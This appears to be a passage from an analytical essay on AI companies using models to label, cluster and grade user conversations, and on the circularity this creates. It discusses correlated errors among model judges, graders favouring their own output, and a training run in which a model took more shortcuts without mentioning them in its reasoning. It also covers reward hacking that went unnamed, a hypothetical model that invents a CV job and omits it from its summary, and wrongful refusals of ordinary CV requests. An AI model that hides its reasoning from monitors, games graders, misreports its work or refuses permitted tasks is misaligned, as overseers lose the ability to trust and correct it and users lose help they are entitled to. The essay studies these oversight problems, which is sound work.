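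The naming model might label this cluster "Help with job applications" in September and "Explain employment gaps" in March. An analyst might conclude that questions about employment gaps had disappeared. If both clusters were labeled "Career advice", she might conclude that demand had grown by two-thirds.

One solution is to cluster the March and September conversations together and count how many in each cluster come from each month. Both months then have the same cluster boundaries. But the company would have to keep the old summaries and repeat the clustering and counting whenever it added a month.

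Another option is to keep the March cluster centres and assign each new summary to the nearest one. But k-means has no "other" category, so the interviews would all count as cover letters. The company would need to set a maximum distance and review any summary beyond it. For tracking a trend over years, a classifier with written definitions is more reliable.

### Routine maintenance

A company that tracks categories for several years should keep a frozen reference set of conversations that people have labelled. The set might contain 1,000 public or volunteered conversations, with at least 30 from every important category and plenty of borderline cases. The company runs its labeller on the set every month. Because the conversations stay the same, any change in the results larger than the normal variation between runs must come from the model, the prompt or the software around them.

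The people who label the set may also start to apply the categories differently over time. Once a year, they should relabel about 100 of the conversations without seeing their earlier answers. Part of the set should also stay private, because a model used as a labeller in the future may have been trained on public conversations and their labels.

A frozen set of conversations gradually becomes less typical of current use. The company can add new conversations each year, but it should report results for the original ones separately so that they can still be compared with earlier results.

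Every label also needs a version number that identifies the prompt, the model, the category definitions, the amount of text the labeller reads, the filter that removes personal details and the rule for choosing conversations. For the ChatGPT study, for example, Chatterji and colleagues cut each message to 5,000 characters before labelling it. Raising that limit could change the labels of long messages even with the same model and prompt. When any of these elements changes, the published chart should show a break.

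The company should also watch the share of conversations labelled "other". A rise usually means that a category is missing, but a fall doesn't always mean that the categories fit better. Between August and November 2025, the share of Claude.ai conversations that fitted neither automation nor augmentation fell from 3.9% to 3.0%. The labeller changed at the same time, so the fall may only mean that the new one assigns one of the two categories more readily.

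New uses can also fit into existing categories without adding to "other". Multimedia grew from 2% to just over 7% of ChatGPT messages in the year to July 2025, with a spike in April after OpenAI released new image-generation features. Requests for a logo and for a fake photo of a classmate could both go under "Create an Image", which would make the category too broad for a safety team.

The company should rerun category discovery on a schedule, perhaps every three months and after every major launch. It can cluster a fresh sample of conversations without using the existing category list, then label the same conversations with that list and compare the results. A cluster that falls mostly under "other" may need a new category. A category that contains several large, unrelated clusters may need to be split.

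New features can make a rare use much more common between two reviews. One category for searching databases and other sources grew from 0.03% to 0.49% of Claude.ai use, which Appel and colleagues link to the release of web search. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, that is an increase from 30 to 490. With an aggregation threshold of 50 conversations, the first review would not have shown this use.

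### When to revise the categories

Keeping the same categories lets the company compare use over time, but the categories gradually fit current use less well. Revising them improves the fit but can make new totals incomparable with old ones. The company can often avoid this tradeoff by splitting a category instead of moving its boundaries. If it splits "Create an Image" into pictures of real people and all other pictures, it can still add the two counts and compare the sum with earlier totals. Moving photo-editing requests out of "Create an Image" would prevent that comparison, because the old totals include those requests and the new ones don't.

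Some category boundaries have to change. When they do, the best solution is to relabel old conversations using the new definitions, if the company still has those conversations. Otherwise, it should publish results under both the old and new definitions for a few months, then retire the old ones. Revising the main list about once a year seems reasonable, since more frequent changes would leave very short trends.

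Which version of the category definitions to use also depends on the decision. A company comparing a new model with an old one before release should grade both with the same definitions, even if those are slightly out of date. A team looking for misuse should use the latest definitions. If it discovers a new kind of fraud in May, it should add a category immediately and accept that the category will have no figures for April.

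## When models define the categories used to shape models

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the model that categorizes users' requests is usually closely related to the assistant that the results help to train. This creates circularity, in which one model or a group of closely related models defines, applies and checks the categories used to shape those same models. Suppose a fault in Claude's training leads it to treat adding a minor invented job to a CV as ordinary editing. Claude may then invent a job for a user, omit this from its summary of the conversation, and later give a good grade to a newer Claude model that does the same thing.

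The table shows which steps Claude performs in Anthropic's published work, and where people have checked them.

| Step | Who performs it | Human check that Anthropic describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer the user | Claude | Users' feedback |
| Summarise the conversation | Claude | Staff read 200 conversations |
| Name the clusters | Claude | Staff checked 183 clusters |
| Score how harmful a conversation is | Claude | Staff scored the same 200 conversations |
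| Write training examples | People and models | None |
| Reply to practice scenarios | Claude | None |
| Grade those replies for training | Claude | None |
| Grade new models in tests | Claude | Staff checked a small number of grades |
| Write conversations to test the labels | Claude | People wrote the list of topics |

These steps come from several projects between 2024 and 2026, and Anthropic has not described a single loop that includes them all. OpenAI similarly uses GPT-5 mini to label messages to ChatGPT and GPT-5 Thinking to grade newer GPT models.

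The overlap could cause four problems. Related models may make the same mistakes. Their categories may omit some kind of bad behaviour, so nobody measures it or trains against it. Users may learn what the assistant accepts and change their requests, so the logs partly reflect earlier training. A measure may stop working once a company trains a model to do well on it.

### Shared mistakes

Suppose 1,000 conversations contain a request for an invented job, and two checks each miss 20% of them. If their mistakes are independent, both checks will miss about 40 of the conversations (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%). If their mistakes coincide, both will miss the same 200, and the second check will catch nothing the first missed.

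Most pairs of models fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for the share of cases that both get wrong:

share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. When both rates are 20%, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

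| Correlation between errors | Cases both miss, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.39 | 102 |
| 1 | 200 |

The middle row uses a measured value. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of them. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

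A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 models and an average ρ of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6 (1/0.39). *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that even 32 models were worth only about two votes on this measure.

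Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed on, so the 0.39 figure may not apply to easy questions, such as whether a conversation is about cooking. People also share mistakes. By the same measure, Kohli's human annotators were worth between four and six votes.

Better models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they may share more of those that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after accounting for shared developers.

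### Clio's test data and harm score

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio mainly on conversations that Claude had written, and Clio recovered the intended topic for 94% of the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that summarising and clustering preserve the topic. But the test can't detect a wrong idea of the topic if Claude applies it both when writing the conversations and when labelling them.

Suppose one topic is the abuse of elderly people, and all of Claude's test examples involve violence. Clio could recognise every example and get a perfect score, but still miss a real conversation in which a man asks how to move his mother's savings into his own account.

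Clio did worse on concerning topics, so the test can reveal some mistakes. A stronger version would use conversations written by people who investigate each kind of abuse and who haven't seen Claude's examples.

The harm score has a similar weakness. When Anthropic looked for misuse that its safety classifiers had missed, it used Claude's concern scores as the reference. This comparison reveals a missed conversation only if Claude gives it a high score. Suppose the classifiers and the score each miss 200 of the same 1,000 harmful conversations. If their errors are independent, the comparison can reveal 160 of the classifiers' 200 misses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, it can reveal 98, and if both miss the same 200 conversations, it reveals none. The comparison therefore becomes less useful as the two agree more closely, even though closer agreement looks reassuring.

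Claude's scores mostly matched those of Anthropic's staff in the 2024 review, so Claude's are unlikely to be badly wrong in general. But the review probably included very few of the conversations that matter here, the harmful ones that the safety tools had missed.

### Graders that favour their own answers

If a model prefers its own writing, that matters little when it labels the topic of a user's request, because the label describes what the user wrote. It matters much more when the model grades an assistant's reply, or chooses between its own list of categories and one written by a product manager.

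The most recent large test is by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They took 620 questions from practising doctors and had eight models answer each one, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For every answer, the researchers calculated:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model

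If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the result is +1. The answer's quality can't produce this difference, because all the judges rank the same text.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judges also ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, although this average includes each model's own answers. Removing the written criteria hardly changed the result. Naming the author of each answer reduced self-preference slightly, so hiding names does little to prevent it.

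Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so a model may sometimes be right about its own answer when the other seven are wrong. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that software can check, such as whether a text contains commas or a program passes a test. Models still tended to pass their own failures more readily than those of other models. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, so this was a large bias in a small number of errors. On a set of medical conversations with less objective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

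Other studies have found much less self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model often can't recognise a wrong answer to a question that it also gets wrong, which can look like a preference for its own work. Correcting for the judges' ability almost eliminated the measured self-preference on a set of maths problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed it on a broad multiple-choice test. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own output, 9 marked it down and 3 did neither. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no clear self-preference when graders followed a detailed rubric, but tested only one model from each of two families.

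Claude Sonnet 4.5, the grader in Anthropic's sycophancy tests, favors its own output on some tasks but not others. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* found it more biased against its own output than any other model tested. Pombal and colleagues found that it was about 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, but had no clear preference in the medical conversations. A company therefore needs to measure its own grader's bias on its own task.

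The effect of a model's bias also depends on what it is comparing. When Sonnet 4.5 compares Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6, all three are Claude models, so a general preference for Claude's style should mostly cancel out. It wouldn't cancel out in a comparison between Claude and ChatGPT, or between Claude's work and a person's. Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes earlier tests, with tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. In later tests, Epoch gave tasks to six recent models and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that let such models grade themselves would have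 rated them more highly than Epoch did.

### Behaviour that never gets a name

OpenAI could not count calculator hacking until someone had noticed and named it. Models can help find such behaviour, but a model that proposes categories may leave out whatever it treats as normal. Using several models will not help in cases like Kohli's 51 sentence pairs, which all nine models got wrong. Companies often have people review the cases on which models disagree, so people may never see a mistake that every model makes.

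Anthropic's study of personal guidance shows how a measure can miss a real problem. The company trained its next models mainly against sycophancy, but it also reports that some people told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Suppose a tenant who can't reach or afford a lawyer asks about an eviction notice. Claude disagrees with her reading of the lease, admits its limits and tells her to hire a lawyer. This reply would pass a check for sycophancy, but she still doesn't know what to do. Unless "refers people to help they can't get" becomes a category, training could make such replies more common without anyone noticing.

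Training against named failures can improve behaviour beyond the tests used to develop the training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built AI agents that developed training methods for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations. But all ten failures already had names and public tests, so the results don't show that the training would fix a failure nobody had thought of.

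### Users who adapt to the model

People stop asking for things that an assistant refuses, or find another way to ask. Suppose 1,000 users each make one CV request a month, and Claude wrongly refuses the 200 requests that contain a phone number. After three months, 150 of those 200 users have learned to delete the number first. Claude now refuses only 50 requests, so the refusal rate has fallen from 20% to 5% although the model hasn't changed. A team that based new training examples on recent requests would include few phone numbers, and Claude would keep refusing requests that contain them.

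If the 150 users had given up instead, the refusal rate would still have fallen to about 6%. The category would also have shrunk, and an analyst might conclude that people had lost interest in help with their CVs.

Nobody seems to have measured how strongly past training shapes later requests in this way. The closest evidence concerns changes within a conversation. According to Anthropic, researchers at Stanford found that friction with Claude was common and often led people to clarify their request or refine their directions. The Oxford group found that refusals and disagreement from Claude were correlated with pushback from users. Both findings make longer-term adaptation plausible, but neither study followed the same people from month to month.

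A company could check whether users have adapted to refusals by comparing new users with experienced ones. If the assistant refuses 20% of CV requests from new users and 5% from experienced users, the experienced users may have learned to avoid refusals. The two groups may also want different things, so it would help to ask people what they have stopped using the assistant for, since conversation logs contain only the requests that people still make.

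### When training spoils the measure

A measure can stop working when a company trains a model to do well on it. The clearest example is a model's written reasoning, which safety teams read for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have greatly overstated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

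Anthropic has made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that it affected about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the second such incident. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning.) This makes Mythos Preview's reasoning weaker evidence, though it doesn't prove that the model hides anything. Some categories depend heavily on such evidence. OpenAI's category for fabricated facts, for example, relies on the reasoning to indicate that the model knew a statement was false.

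The same thing could happen with grades for sycophancy. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 replies are sycophantic, and the grader catches the 80 obvious cases but misses the 20 subtle ones. Training against the grader then reduces the obvious cases to 20, but the subtle ones rise to 30.

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious cases, which the grader catches | 80 | 20 |
| Subtle cases, which it misses | 20 | 30 |
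| All sycophantic replies | 100 | 50 |
| Share that the grader catches | 80% | 40% |

Sycophancy has fallen by half, not by the three-quarters that the grader's results indicate. Correcting for the grader's old error rate hardly helps. If the company still assumes that the grader catches 80% of cases, it will estimate that 25 sycophantic replies remain when there are 50. The company has to measure the grader's error rate again after every round of training.

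In the personal guidance study, one copy of Claude graded replies during training and another Claude model graded the finished models. If both miss the same subtle flattery, the test won't detect an increase in it. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and the staff who checked some of the grades by hand might have noticed a large effect.

### The case for letting models do this work

The strongest argument for using models is that the logs are too large and too private for people to do most of this work. A second check is also much better than none, even if its errors are correlated with those of the first. In the earlier example, one check misses 200 harmful conversations, and adding another whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 with the first reduces the number to 102. It would be a mistake to report that only 40 remained, because that figure assumes the errors are independent.

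People have compared many of the labels with their own, and agreement was often good on clear questions such as a conversation's topic. Models have also found faults that people had not listed, such as Anthropic's classifiers flagging Dungeons & Dragons players. A search by a model would have caught calculator hacking before release. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' best training methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

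These are good reasons to keep using models, but circularity does the least damage when people use a model to decide where to look and can confirm what it finds. For example, a person can easily tell from a Dungeons & Dragons player's requests that the player isn't planning a murder, even if a model named the cluster. When a model's results indicate that a problem is rare or has gone away, there is often nothing for a person to confirm, so the company needs evidence from another source.

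### Human labels and models from other developers

Labels from people provide the most direct evidence of mistakes that models share. The sample should include conversations on which all the models agree, since comparing the models' labels won't reveal shared mistakes there. For rare behaviour, a random sample will contain too few of these mistakes, so it would be more efficient to build a reference set from confirmed investigations, complaints, and examples written by people who know the subject.

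Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that statistical corrections can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. Companies will often be in this position when they test a new model, because the new model is usually better than the one grading it.

Using a labeller from another developer does little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true or false, and read each model's judgment from its internal activity in two ways. With the first method, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the example with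 two 20% error rates, reducing the correlation by 0.1 would prevent only 16 joint misses in every 1,000 cases. A company would often gain more from a more accurate labeller than from one made by another developer.

Different models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

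Choosing a panel's models carefully helps somewhat. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and swapped at most two members, which raised one measure of diversity by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1–1.1 percentage points. Some of the strongest models were nearly duplicates of each other, so the swaps replaced models ranked in the top six with models ranked 15th or lower.

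An outside model is more useful against self-preference, because none of the writing being compared is its own. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of models from five families reduced the bias without eliminating it. To protect its users' privacy, a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines instead of sending conversations to a competitor.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no human labels. A company could give two labellers the statements "the user asks for an invented job" and "the user does not ask for an invented job" separately. Exactly one must be true, so if both labellers accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. The number of such contradictions is a minimum for their shared errors. A low number is not evidence that the labels are right, because two labellers that consistently give the same wrong answer never contradict themselves.

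### Evidence from outside the conversations

For its study of Claude Code, METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. METR then checked Claude's judgments against known completion times from an earlier study of developers, which had been measured independently of Claude. Anthropic reports that the two were correlated, but gives no figure.

Correlation alone isn't enough to calculate how much time people save. Suppose three tasks take one, two and four hours without Claude's help, and Claude estimates two, four and eight. The correlation is perfect, but every estimate is double the true time. If a developer finishes the longest task in an hour with Claude's help, the real speedup is fourfold and the estimated one is eightfold. If the tasks are similar, an error by a constant factor would cancel out when METR compares newer Claude models with older ones. METR's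 early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time, and this comparison is more reliable than any single figure for hours saved.

Other categories could use the same kind of check. Payment records can confirm that a cluster of accounts belongs to one reseller, and a test suite can show whether code that Claude called finished runs. Personal advice is harder to check because its outcome may take months to appear and isn't in the transcript. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they have received guidance. The answers would come from the people concerned, although those who agree to an interview may not be typical.

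### Outside researchers and held-back categories

Outside researchers are most useful for finding questions that a company has not asked. The Stanford group found that more than half of the Claude conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Anthropic writes that its partners pursued research "we would not have thought to design ourselves". Their contracts let them publish results that are inconvenient for Anthropic, although the company kept the right to review the work for accuracy, privacy and confidential information.

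But Claude still answered the researchers' questions about each conversation. If Claude tends to overestimate how consequential a task is, the Stanford result will be too high, and the researchers could not read the conversations to check. Anthropic could reduce this dependence on Claude by having another developer's model answer the same questions inside Anthropic's own systems, then giving the researchers both sets of results.

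A company can also hold some categories back from training and use them only for tests. Anthropic could train on one kind of pushback, such as criticism of Claude's first assessment, and test on another, such as a lot of one-sided detail. If sycophancy falls in both cases, the model has probably learned something more general than how to pass the training scenarios. The test should also use a different grader, because holding back a category helps little if the same grader misses the same flattery in both training and testing.

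Chen and colleagues used this design when they checked their agents' methods on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. It works only while the held-back results do not influence training. Suppose a company tries ten equally good training methods and keeps the one with the best score on the held-back test. If chance typically moves each score by one point, the winning score will overstate that method's performance by about 1.5 points. A company that has used a held-back category to choose between models should treat it as part of the training process from then on, and hold back a new one for the next test.
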